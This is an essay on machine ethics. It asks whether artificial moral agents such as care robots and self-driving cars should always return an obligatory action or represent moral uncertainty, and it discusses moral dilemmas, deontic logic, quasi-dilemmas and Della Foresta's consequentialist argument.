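# Moral dilemmas in machine ethics: a definite verdict every time, or moral uncertainty

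## What moral dilemmas and moral uncertainty are

Machine ethics is the field, shared between computer science and moral philosophy, that studies how to build machines whose choices are morally acceptable. In one of its standard cases, a care-home robot reminds a resident to take a medicine she needs. She acknowledges the reminder, but the robot's sensors show that she has not taken the pill. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated this scene, which they call the Medication Dilemma, and gave the robot three options. It can report the missed dose at once to an off-site care worker, which may protect the resident's health but bypasses her. It can record the missed dose in a log that the care worker reads several times a week and reset its timer, which respects her choice but leaves her untreated. Or it can remind her again, but if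 it keeps reminding her and never reports the missed dose, she still goes untreated.

Asking the public does not settle the matter. *Ethics 4.0* reports an experiment in which people who were not health professionals considered a similar case, where a patient refuses medicine from a human or robot carer. Participants judged it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal and saw the carer who did so as warmer, but they saw the carer who overrode the patient as more competent and trustworthy. These findings give conflicting guidance to a designer who wants a robot that people both approve of and trust.

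A robot with a program for such choices is an artificial moral agent, which is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. The definition requires neither consciousness nor free will. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a scale by the philosopher James Moor that helps to place such a robot. An airliner's autopilot is low on the scale, because its makers designed it to be safe but put no ethics into its software. Human beings are at the top, because they can make moral judgments and justify them. The care robot is in between, because it uses moral premises to work out what to do. It is also a narrow system, meaning one built for a single kind of task, such as driving or handing out medicine.

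### Theories, verdicts and dilemmas

A moral theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. Two families of theory dominate the debate about machines, consequentialism and deontology. According to consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best consequences. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, adds that the agent must judge those consequences impartially, giving no extra weight to itself or its owner. A consequentialist care robot would estimate how each option turns out for everyone affected (the resident's health, her distress at being reported, the care worker's time) and choose the option with the best overall result. According to deontology, some acts are required or forbidden whatever their consequences. A deontologist may hold that the robot must respect a competent adult's refusal, however much good overriding it would do.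 But many deontologists also recognise a duty to protect people from harm, so a single deontological theory can support both sides of the conflict over the pill. Virtue ethics, which is less common in machine ethics, starts from the character of the agent. Ramanayake and Nallur drew on it for their robot.

Moral theories classify actions as forbidden, permissible (allowed but not required) or obligatory. If only one of a robot's options is allowed, that option is obligatory. If two options tie for best, a consequentialist robot may take either, and neither is obligatory on its own.

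A moral dilemma is a choice in which every available action violates some moral requirement. In the usual structure, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the agent ought to do each of two things and could do either, but cannot do both. Many philosophers call a dilemma "genuine" only if neither requirement outweighs the other. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who built some of the first artificial moral agents, use the word more loosely. In their reply to critics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they count a case as a dilemma when two or more duties conflict, and they expect a good principle to resolve it.

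Whether a machine faces a dilemma depends partly on how its designers turn moral considerations into permissions. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, show this with a program that moderates a social network. Someone has posted "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned child, and the program must remove the post or leave it up. Removal has one point in its favour, the protection of children, and one against, the loss of a historical document. Leaving the post up has two points in its favour, because the picture is in the public domain and historically important, and one against, the child's dignity. The same considerations lead to different results under different rules. If an option needs two favourable points to be permissible, only leaving the post up qualifies, so it is obligatory. If one favourable point is enough,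 both options are permissible. If any point against an option rules it out, neither is permissible and the program is in a dilemma.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

Empirical uncertainty is doubt about the facts, including what an action will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give a patient with a minor skin complaint one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill the patient, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100. With even odds, B and C are each worth 0 on average (half of 100 plus half of −100), while A is worth 90. So Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of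 the others would do her patient more good. Jill knows what matters, and a laboratory test that told B and C apart would end her difficulty.

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is right, and it can remain when all the facts are known. In the care home case, a conscientious nurse could know that the missed dose will cause the resident two days of pain and no lasting harm, that the resident understands this, and that a call to the care worker would lead to her taking the pill. The nurse could still be unsure whether sparing the resident two days of pain justifies going over her head. The nurse can hold a degree of belief, or credence, in each moral view, on a scale from 0 to 1, such as 0.7 in one and 0.3 in another.

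Disagreement between people is also distinct from moral uncertainty, though the two often occur together. Baum and Slavkovik count a lack of agreement on principles as one source of moral uncertainty, which makes sense for a designer who has to serve a divided public. But people who disagree may each be certain of their own view, and a programmer can make a machine treat one view as certain even when the people it works among reject it.

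### Writing the ethics in, or letting the machine learn it

One of the two basic ways to give a machine an ethics is top-down design, in which designers write the principles into the program. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their simulated robot two such rules: it must not disobey the resident, and it must report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder to take medicine and then does not take it. Top-down design is difficult because the rules must fit every situation the machine will meet. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that a self-driving car governed by a rule book would need nearly 200 rules, ranked in several ways, to fit local expectations.

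In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or from feedback on its behaviour. It can learn unwritten local customs, but it has no definition of ethical conduct to check what it learns against, so it may also copy people's bad habits.

Many designs combine learning with fixed rules. *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, describes one example. They gave a learning program cases in which people had already settled on the right decision, and the program derived a general principle from them. They then installed that principle in Nao, a small humanoid robot, to handle patients' refusals of medicine. Nao weighs three duties: to secure the benefit of the drug, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Under the principle, Nao challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would badly neglect the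 patient's welfare. A supervisor, usually a doctor, enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and how much benefit is at stake and when it would be lost. As time passes, the balance of the duties shifts, and Nao moves from waiting to reminding the patient, then e-mails the supervisor if harm or a considerable loss of benefit is near. All the learning took place before Nao dealt with patients, so the principle it applies to them is fixed.

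### Three questions that the debate runs together

Being decisive, being predictable and being committed to one moral theory are separate properties, and a machine's designer can choose each one separately. People who argue about how a machine should handle dilemmas often treat them as a single property.

A machine may not always return an action. Suppose a robot has only Ramanayake and Nallur's two written rules, and the resident orders it to tell no one about the pill. Reporting breaks the first rule and silence breaks the second, so the program has no answer unless somebody has ranked the rules. (Their own robot has further machinery for deciding when to bend a rule.) Baum and Slavkovik's model of moral choice explicitly includes a fallback for when no option is permissible. The machine may take the least objectionable option, ask a person, or put the decision off. Abstention means declining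 to give a verdict or passing the choice to a person. It is easy to confuse with a verdict to call someone. In one of the cases the Andersons discuss, a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine, and the doctor has left instructions to contact her if the patient drinks heavily. A robot that refuses the wine and contacts the doctor has reached a verdict, whereas one that contacts her because its program has no answer has abstained.

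A machine is deterministic if it always takes the same action given the same inputs. The inputs include the time and the history of the case, so Nao can wait at ten o'clock and e-mail the doctor at noon and still be deterministic. Determinism does not guarantee that anyone can foresee what the machine will do. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that a neural network trained on the conduct of care workers may not act consistently even in situations from its own training data. Such a network is still deterministic if it has stopped learning and contains no random step. Its inconsistency, a serious fault in a care robot, must then come from departing from the care workers' example or treating nearly identical cases differently.

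A machine can represent one moral view or several. Nao has three duties but only one view, because it weighs them by a single settled principle and represents no uncertainty about that principle. A machine with several views contains several such principles, along with some record of how much trust each deserves. Designers can write the views in or take them from data. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) takes them from data by sorting people into a small number of classes with distinct moral preferences and using the classes as the rival views.

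Here are six possible machines, with a different combination of answers for each.

| Machine | Always returns an action? | Same action for the same inputs? | More than one moral view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals the expected welfare of each option and takes the highest, with a fixed order for ties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the same, but breaks ties at random | Yes | No | No |
| Follows two unranked rules and stops when they conflict | No | Yes (it stops every time) | No |
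| Scores each option on several views, weights the scores by credence and takes the highest total, with a fixed order for ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picks one of its views at random, with odds set by credence, and obeys it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acts only if all its views agree, and otherwise calls a nurse | No | Yes | Yes |

People tend to overlook the fourth machine. In the care home, it could be programmed with two moral views, one that gives most weight to the resident's refusal and one that gives most weight to her health. Reporting, logging and reminding each get a score under each view. The program multiplies each score by the credence assigned to that view, adds up the results for each option and carries out the option with the largest sum. Baum and Slavkovik define a function like this, which also averages over uncertainty about the facts. The same scores and credences give the same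 answer on every run. The uncertainty is in these inputs, so an observer who saw only the robot's behaviour might never notice it.

Authors in this literature conflate these properties. Della Foresta asks for a consistent machine ethic, takes "consistent" to mean predictable, and concludes that the machine must use a single kind of theory. The weighted robot is predictable in the sense of being deterministic, but it uses two kinds.

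Della Foresta holds one of the two main positions in the debate, which is that a machine should follow a single moral theory that gives it an obligatory action in every case, including dilemmas. Della Foresta thinks this theory should be consequentialist, ranking all the options by the value of their outcomes.

The rival position is that designers should build moral uncertainty into the machine, so that it assigns some credence to each of several moral views. It would then choose by a rule that takes all of them into account, and in some versions it would leave certain choices to a person.

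## Real dilemmas and apparent ones

A machine that always names an obligatory action can be right every time only if there is always a right action to name. A designer who is morally uncertain can make the same assumption. For example, assigning credence 0.7 to the view that one duty overrides the other and 0.3 to the reverse leaves no credence for the possibility that neither does. Both positions therefore depend in part on whether a correct moral theory could ever leave an agent with no right action.

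Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory could not allow genuine dilemmas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. Some conflicts are not genuine dilemmas, because one duty clearly outweighs the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The man ought to return what he borrowed, but he also ought to protect people from harm, and protecting people plainly matters more. The choice in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* is much harder. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she may save one of her two children and must choose which, and that both will die if she refuses. Ranking her duties cannot help her, because both children's claims on her come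 from the same duty.

### The argument from regret

The philosopher Bernard Williams took his main example from Aeschylus. Agamemnon commands a fleet bound for Troy, but bad weather is holding it in port. A prophet says the fleet can sail only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter, and he does. As commander he ought to further the expedition, but as her father he ought not to kill her.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Williams compared moral conflict with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Someone who finds that two of her beliefs contradict each other, and decides which is true, has no reason to keep the other. But someone who gives up one thing she wanted for another may still miss what she gave up. Williams thought moral conflict resembles a conflict of desires. Agamemnon might act for the best and still be right to regret what he did, so the duty he acted against remained after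 he decided.

Later defenders of dilemmas often put the argument in terms of guilt. Whichever child Sophie saves, she will feel guilty, and we would think less of her if she did not. But guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so Sophie does wrong whatever she does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two replies that opponents can make. The first is that the argument assumes its conclusion. An army medic who saves a soldier by amputating his leg with too little anaesthetic will feel intense regret, though she has done nothing wrong. Guilt, unlike regret, includes the belief that one has done wrong, so anyone who insists that Sophie ought to feel guilt, and not only regret, has already decided that she acted wrongly. The second reply is that guilt can make sense without wrongdoing. Bill is driving carefully and has the right of way when a boy on a sled slides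 under his car and dies. Bill is blameless, but most people would find it chilling if he calmly remarked that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, argues that Williams still has to explain why an agent should regret not acting on a reason that another reason has defeated.

I think these replies defeat the argument as a proof, because both sides can explain why Sophie feels as she does. But the argument can still help designers. Ross held that a person who breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need should make it up to the person she let down, even though she did no wrong. By the same reasoning, a care robot that overrides a resident's wishes could tell her and explain why, whether or not its choice was a real dilemma.

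### Consistent rules that collide

Another argument against dilemmas is that a moral code that produces them must contradict itself. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus answered this in 1980 by defining a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Defence lawyers, for example, have a duty to keep their clients' secrets and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes reporting a client's perjury. These duties often collide, but they are consistent because they would not collide in a world where clients never lied under oath. The rules are inconsistent in Williams's example of a man who thinks that he ought to avoid all blood sports and ought to go foxhunting, because he could not obey both in any world.

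Marcus concluded that dilemmas can arise without any fault in the moral code or the agent, because people act in circumstances they only partly control. Even a theory with a single principle can produce them, as when someone owes the same thing to two people and can give it to only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains that she also held that the unmet duty stays in force, and that guilt about it is useful because it moves people to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer dilemmas arise. She later conceded that the duty to reduce dilemmas is burdensome and can itself conflict with living a full life.

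A care home could apply Marcus's advice to the missed pill by asking each resident, on arrival, whether she wants the robot to report missed doses. The advice is useful even to someone who thinks every conflict has an answer. Marcus's definition of consistency is less useful to a programmer, who can show that a robot's rules can all be obeyed together in some situation without learning anything about the situations the robot will meet.

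### The derivation in deontic logic

A stronger argument against the existence of real dilemmas uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation, to derive a contradiction from the description of a dilemma and two plausible principles. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) gives an example. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, both at seven, and the two places are far apart. Let A be going to the airport and B going to the gym. OA means that Mary ought to do A, and CA means that she can do A.

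1. OA: Mary ought to go to the airport.
2. OB: Mary ought to go to the gym.
3. Not C(A and B): she cannot do both.
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle: someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. O(A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
6. If O(A and B), then C(A and B). This is an instance of the principle that "ought" implies "can".
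7. Not O(A and B), from lines 3 and 6.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned from all these premises could derive that Mary ought to burn down the gym. Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction must deny that dilemmas exist, give up agglomeration, or give up the principle that "ought" implies "can".

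Opponents such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman deny that lines 1 to 3 are ever true together. On their view, either one of Mary's promises outweighs the other, or she has a single duty to keep one of the two. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg accepted dilemmas and rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". Williams kept that principle and rejected agglomeration. He would say that Mary thinks she ought to keep each promise, but that nobody in her position thinks she ought to keep both.

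If we reject agglomeration altogether, we lose the usual proofs of some obvious conclusions. Beirlaen gives an example from the logician John Horty. The law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to perform some other service for his country. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight, so he obviously ought to perform the other service. But the usual proof of this first combines his two obligations into one, which requires agglomeration. Beirlaen proposes restricting the principle so that two obligations combine only if the agent can fulfil both. The proof then works for Smith, who can fulfil both of his, while line 5 no longer follows in Mary's case because she cannot. I find this position better than Williams's because it explains why agglomeration seems so natural in ordinary cases.

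A second derivation does not use agglomeration. It assumes that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden, and that if an act is obligatory, so is whatever it makes unavoidable. Mary ought to go to the gym, and going there makes missing her friend at the airport unavoidable, so she ought to miss her friend. But she also ought to meet her friend, so missing her is both obligatory and forbidden, which the first principle rules out.

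The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the better argument because its principles have a stronger claim to be true by virtue of what "ought" means. Defenders of dilemmas usually attack the second principle, which has a well-known problem. A passer-by who ought to bandage an injured man can do so only if there is an injured man, but it hardly follows that there ought to be one. In 1996, Marcus rejected both principles. A milder response is that an obligation to perform an act extends only to what logically follows from that act. The derivation would then fail, because Mary misses her friend due to the distance between the airport and the gym, not as a matter of logic.

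The logic therefore shows what accepting each position requires giving up, but not which position is right. Examples do not settle the question either. Defenders of dilemmas can always describe another terrible case and ask what the agent ought to do, but if an opponent cannot answer, that shows only that she does not know which duty prevails. In symmetrical cases, she can reply that the agent's duty is to do one or the other. If two strangers are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few people would say that the rescuer does wrong, whichever one she saves. That reply is harder to accept in Sophie's case, because every option seems to be forbidden and she must name the child who will die.

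Even there, the two camps agree on a good deal. Both can say that Sophie should save one child, since refusing to choose would kill both. They disagree about whether she does wrong in saving one. Richardson (2018), in *Moral Reasoning*, separates the question of what makes moral claims true from the question of how to reason about conflicting considerations. Someone who designs a robot mainly needs an answer to the question about reasoning, and can make progress on it while the philosophical dispute continues. (Consequentialists mostly regard the dispute as closed, because on their view some option always has the best outcome or ties for it.)

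### Four situations behind one message

Suppose a care robot's program reports that it has found no single best option. Four different situations could produce this message, and a good response to one may be a bad response to another.

The designers may have left two duties unranked, such as obeying the resident and reporting her missed pill. Sometimes the right ranking is obvious to people but missing from the program. Any care worker could say that "never leave a resident alone in the bath" comes before "answer every call". The remedy is to add the missing priority.

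The options may be exactly tied. Two residents in neighbouring rooms, equally thirsty and equally far from the robot, ask for a glass of water at the same moment. The robot may go to either first, and it could toss a coin to choose. Looking for a reason to prefer one of them would only make both wait. If one resident were slightly thirstier, the robot should go to that resident first.

It may also be impossible to compare the options on a common scale. Say the robot has one free hour. It can take a resident to a religious service that means a great deal to her, or it can help another resident through exercises that may let her walk again. Perhaps neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. We can test for this by improving one option slightly, for instance by adding five minutes to the exercises. If the options had been exactly tied, the longer session would now be the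 better choice. If it still isn't better, the options were not tied. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* recounts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that dilemmas can arise in this way. He held that the sources of value cannot always be compared, so some conflicts between them may have no resolution.

A program that gives every option a single number cannot represent this situation, because it can only rank one option above the other or report a tie. The decision should be one that somebody can take responsibility for. Marcus suggested that when two choices are both morally acceptable, a person may decide between them by asking what kind of person she wants to be. That question doesn't apply to a robot, but the residents and staff can ask what kind of home they want to live and work in, and adopt a policy.

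Doubt about which duty takes priority is different from a genuine dilemma, because one duty does take priority and the agent does not know which. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) warns against confusing the two. It calls for more information or thought if there is time, and for a rule for acting in doubt if there is not. Tossing a coin would be a mistake. If the designers have a credence of 0.7 that respecting the resident's refusal is right and 0.3 that overriding it is, then, leaving aside how much is at stake on each side, a robot that respects the refusal has a 70 per cent chance of doing the right thing, compared with 50 per cent for a robot that tosses a coin.

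### Quasi-dilemmas

So far the list of options has been fixed, but in practice a robot may be stuck only because its program has not found a better plan. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) defines a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which the agent is aware of several courses of action that each violate some of its moral requirements, and is not immediately aware of any that satisfies them all, though one may exist.

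The main example adapts the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between letting a runaway vehicle kill five people and diverting it so that it kills one. Here the agent is in the cab of a train whose brakes have failed, with five railway workers on the track ahead. A switch would send the train onto another track, where it would kill one person, and the train will reach the junction in about ten seconds. The usual puzzle allows only these two options, but a real cab has many buttons and levers, and one of them might work an emergency brake. The agent could spend some of the ten seconds finding out.

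An agent can show that a dilemma is only apparent by finding one way out, but to show that it is real, the agent would have to rule out every possible plan, which is rarely feasible. So a robot in the real world will almost never be able to establish that it faces a real dilemma. If it is programmed to treat a dilemma as real too early, and a way out existed, it will break a moral requirement unnecessarily.

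How the robot should search depends on why it has no solution yet. If it has more possible plans than it can check in time, it can keep computing without touching anything for as long as the situation allows. If it lacks some fact about its surroundings, such as what a lever does, it may have to act to find out. That is riskier, since the wrong lever could make things worse or make the only solution impossible. Some experiments have almost no downside, and Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a few, such as shouting and waving at the workers, may even be obligatory.

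They also describe a military drone that has identified a terrorist who will soon kill twelve people. If it fires now, it will hit four civilians standing nearby. Limiting the drone's program to firing or holding fire builds in a dilemma that it might not face if it could also consider luring the terrorist away.

Kasenberg and colleagues did not build a system that does this, and they concede that working out which plans are morally relevant is an instance of a notoriously hard problem in AI. Still, I think their point should affect how engineers test these machines, because if every test presents exactly two bad options, a robot can pass them all without looking for a third.

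### The bridge robot

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated robot that starts with unranked duties and learns the ranking from criticism. It moves on a small grid and has to carry a package from one shore to the other over a narrow bridge, which is the only way across. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out in time. If the robot moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

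The robot learns to deliver packages by reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error which moves earn the most reward. Baum and colleagues add a filter, which they call a moral shield, that removes some moves before the robot chooses. The filter uses rules that link a fact to a duty. For example, if a person is on the bridge, the robot should wait, and if a person is drowning, the robot should rescue them. The rules follow a logic that Horty developed, in which each rule holds unless a higher-ranking rule defeats it.

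Now suppose that one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge, blocking the robot's path to the first. The robot has learned both rules but no priority between them. The program goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether any next move fits both duties. To start the rescue the robot must move down, towards the bridge, and to wait it must not. So the program records that the two duties exclude each other.
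2. It looks for sets of rules that the robot can follow together. There are two, one containing only the rule to wait and the other only the rule to rescue.
3. It picks one of the sets at random. Say it picks waiting.
4. The filter removes the downward move. The robot may still go left, right or up, stand idle, or pull out anyone in the water next to it, and it picks whichever of these its training favours.
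5. A moral judge, who may be a human observer, tells the robot that it should have rescued the person, because the person was drowning.
6. The program checks that it has a rule linking drowning to rescue. It does, so the program simply ranks that rule above the rule to wait.

From then on the robot chooses rescue whenever the two duties conflict. The judge gives feedback only when the robot has done wrong, so if the program had happened to pick rescue in step 3, it would have learned nothing and picked at random again the next time.

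The robot always has some action to take. Before the correction it may choose different duties in identical situations, and afterwards it always chooses the same one. It never represents more than one moral view, because it has a single set of rules with a single ranking, even when that ranking is incomplete. Baum and colleagues do not claim that the situation on the bridge is a real dilemma. Like the Andersons, they use the word loosely, and they leave open whether one of the actions is right. Until the judge intervenes, though, the program treats a missing priority as a tie.

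Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype and changed one of the duties. The robot must now avoid pushing anyone off the bridge, rather than wait while someone is on it. Dargasz treats this duty as a constraint, which a filter can enforce by blocking dangerous moves. A rescue is a task that takes a series of moves, so a separately trained part of the program takes control until the rescue is done. In first experiments, the robot learned its reasons from feedback and acted in accordance with them.

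The design infers too much from one correction. After a judge tells the robot once that it should have gone to the rescue, it will put rescue first every time, even when the push would probably kill the person on the bridge and the swimmer is almost beyond help. Dargasz acknowledges that people's intuitions about the case shift with these probabilities, and discusses the design's neglect of them as a problem.

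Human judges may also disagree. If one supervisor criticises the robot for failing to rescue someone and another later criticises it for pushing someone off the bridge, the program will have ranked each rule above the other, leaving it with no consistent ranking. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research. In Dargasz's prototype the judge is a program with fixed rules, so the robot has not yet had to learn from people who disagree.

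## The argument that a machine should always return an obligatory action

A robot whose supervisors have ranked its duties in opposite orders can reach the moment of choice with no verdict. Della Foresta builds his case for a consequentialist machine on what would happen then. He was thinking mainly of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly human abilities across all kinds of task, but he applies the argument to narrow systems such as cars as well. It has five premises and a conclusion:

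1. A moral theory has to guide action. If it prescribes nothing in some situation, it has failed at one of its main jobs.
2. A machine whose theory prescribes nothing can halt, carry on towards its goal as if nothing had happened, or improvise.
3. Halting and carrying on can harm people, and nobody can predict what an improvising machine will do.
4. A theory with several principles may prescribe nothing because the principles conflict. A theory with a single value avoids this, because it ranks every option on one scale.
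5. Consequentialism has a single value, and a computer can calculate which option ranks highest.
6. So designers should give the machine a consequentialist ethic, which will have it "return a morally obligatory action every time".

Della Foresta asks why anyone would deliberately design uncertainty into something as important as ethical behaviour.

He gives two reasons for thinking that consequentialism suits computers. One is that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen had already programmed a version of it, hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. For each person an action affects, someone has to supply the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from −2 to 2), its duration and its probability. The program then multiplies these three numbers and adds up the results for everyone, which is easy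 arithmetic.

Della Foresta's other reason is weaker. He expects a general intelligence to be "teleological", as consequentialism is, because every machine has a function. But a machine built to follow fixed rules also has a function, and consequentialism is teleological in a different sense, because it judges acts by their results.

### The two networked cars

Della Foresta illustrates the argument with two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway. Car A, in the right lane, carries five people, and car B, in the left lane, carries one. The cars can exchange messages, and each has data on how many people it is carrying. A third car, C, driven by a human, speeds out of control onto the motorway and is about to hit A.

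| Option | What happens | People affected | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | A takes no evasive action and C hits its side | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| S1 | A brakes or accelerates hard, which may start a chain of collisions | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| S2 | B runs itself off the road and A swerves into the empty lane | At least 6 | At least 1 |

He treats a lower number in either column as better and concludes that the two cars are morally obliged to carry out S2. He admits that this is oversimplified and that a real machine would use probabilities.

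The counts do not establish his verdict, because each is only a minimum. "At least 1" is true whether S2 harms one person or thirty. To compare the options, the cars need estimates. Suppose that S0 and S1 would each harm six people on average. S2 would certainly harm B's occupant, and B might also hit a coach on the hard shoulder and harm the 20 people inside. Della Foresta's table is accurate whatever the chance of hitting the coach. But if that chance is 10 per cent, S2 harms 3 people on average (1 plus a tenth of 20) and is the best option, and if it is 30 per cent, S2 harms 7 on average and is the worst.

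The column for people affected does not help, since "more than 5" and "at least 6" mean the same thing when counting whole people. In the column for people harmed, a broken wrist also counts the same as a death. If S0 would break five people's wrists and S2 would kill B's occupant, S2 would have the lower count, but most consequentialists would not favour it.

Suppose that B's manufacturer, hoping to please buyers, has programmed the car always to protect its own occupant. B stays in its lane, so A must choose between S0 and S1. The counts for those two are identical, so on these figures neither action is obligatory. The example is meant to show that consequentialism always picks out a right action, but in this case it picks out none, though better estimates might favor one of the two.

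Della Foresta draws a different lesson from this version, that we get the best results if, and only if, all artificial moral agents share an impartial consequentialism. But sharing the theory may not be enough if the cars cannot exchange messages. If B expects A to stay in its lane, leaving the road would only add another victim, so B stays. If A expects B to stay, swerving would cause another crash, so A stays. Each car does the best it can given what the other does, and S2 never happens. *Hedonistic utilitarianism*, a book that defends the theory, replies to this kind of objection that general conformity to it guarantees the best outcome once we properly account for collective action. Della Foresta's cars can act collectively because they are networked, but they share the road with human drivers, who are not networked.

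The cars may not need to share a consequentialist ethics either. Manufacturers could agree on one traffic rule, that networked cars cooperate to reduce the number of people injured, and otherwise program the cars to follow ordinary duties. Those cars would also carry out S2.

### Conflicting maxims in a Kantian machine

The main alternative that Della Foresta considers comes from the philosopher Thomas Powers, whose *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) explores how a computer might apply Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy that links a circumstance, an action and a purpose, such as "when I am short of money, I will make a promise I don't intend to keep, in order to get a loan". If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises and the policy would no longer work,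 so the maxim is forbidden. Acting on a maxim that passes the test is obligatory if the opposite maxim fails, and merely permissible if the opposite also passes.

Powers considers three ways to program the test:

- **Mere consistency:** the machine deduces its actions directly from the facts.
- **Commonsense reasoning:** the machine uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. A care robot might conclude that it should let a resident sleep, then withdraw that conclusion when it senses that she has fallen.
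- **Coherency:** the machine checks whether a new maxim fits with those it already accepts, much as a person revises a set of beliefs.

Powers himself warns in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that a consistency test might be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

Della Foresta calls the approach very promising but lists several faults. One is that it leaves no room for supererogation, which means doing more than duty requires. This is an odd complaint, since his own theory makes the best action always obligatory and so leaves no room for supererogation either. He thinks the Kantian machine's inability to rank two conflicting maxims disqualifies it. In the case of the missed pill, "when a competent adult refuses treatment, I will respect her refusal" and "when someone's health is at risk, I will get help" could both be universal laws, so the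 test approves both and gives neither priority.

That is a good objection to a machine that has only the test, but designers can add a way to settle conflicts. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright has proposed a Kantian one. Her *Rightful Machines* argues that machines should first follow what Kant called duties of right, which everyone could accept, and not duties of virtue, which people dispute in particular cases. Her *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* adds that a logic for legal obligations should expose conflicts so that lawmakers or programmers can write explicit qualifications into the rules. For example, the rule about refusals could become "respect a competent adult's refusal unless her life is in danger". This works for conflicts that somebody finds in advance, but a machine that meets an unforeseen one would still need a fallback.

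Designers do not need Kant to settle conflicts, either. The corrected bridge robot ranks its duties and Nao weighs its own, so both can reach verdicts without reducing morality to a single value. A machine that is unsure which moral theory is right can also reach a verdict, by weighing the theories. So even if designers should insist on a verdict every time, they do not have to choose consequentialism to get one.

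Della Foresta considers one combination of theories, in which the machine maximises good outcomes in a crisis and follows Kantian maxims the rest of the time. He worries that this commits the designer to moral particularism, the view that moral judgments are made case by case rather than from general principles, and so makes the machine inconsistent. But "if someone's life is at risk, maximise welfare, and otherwise follow these maxims" is itself a general principle. A program could apply it consistently if the designers had defined what counts as a risk to life.

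### What a machine can do without a verdict

Della Foresta's argument needs the claim that a moral theory must pick out one action in every situation, which is stronger than the plausible claim that it must guide action. A theory that settles nearly all of a care robot's choices gives it a great deal of guidance, and may still rule out some options in the remaining cases. For instance, it might leave open whether to report a missed pill or log it, but clearly forbid the robot to hide the pill in the resident's food.

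A standard of right action is also different from a procedure for deciding what to do. Stenseke points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) that the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard, not as a strict decision procedure. Designers can make the same distinction. Even if a machine's moral theory has gaps, its program can always return an action if it includes instructions for cases where the theory gives no verdict.

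Della Foresta's list of halting, carrying on and improvising is incomplete because it omits fallbacks that designers choose in advance, such as taking the least objectionable option or searching for a better plan. A machine that follows one of these is not improvising. He accepts that halting may be reasonable where a human supervisor can take over, but objects to it where nobody is supervising. The harm a halted machine does also depends on where it stops, since a robot stopped in a corridor is less dangerous than a car stopped in a fast lane.

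The argument still supports the engineering requirement that designers decide in advance what the machine will do when its moral theory gives no verdict. Della Foresta is right that ignoring a moral conflict is a bad response to it. If a care robot cannot settle a conflict between two duties and resumes its cleaning round, it has in effect chosen to leave the resident untreated, even though nobody decided that it should.

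### Ties and rival consequentialisms

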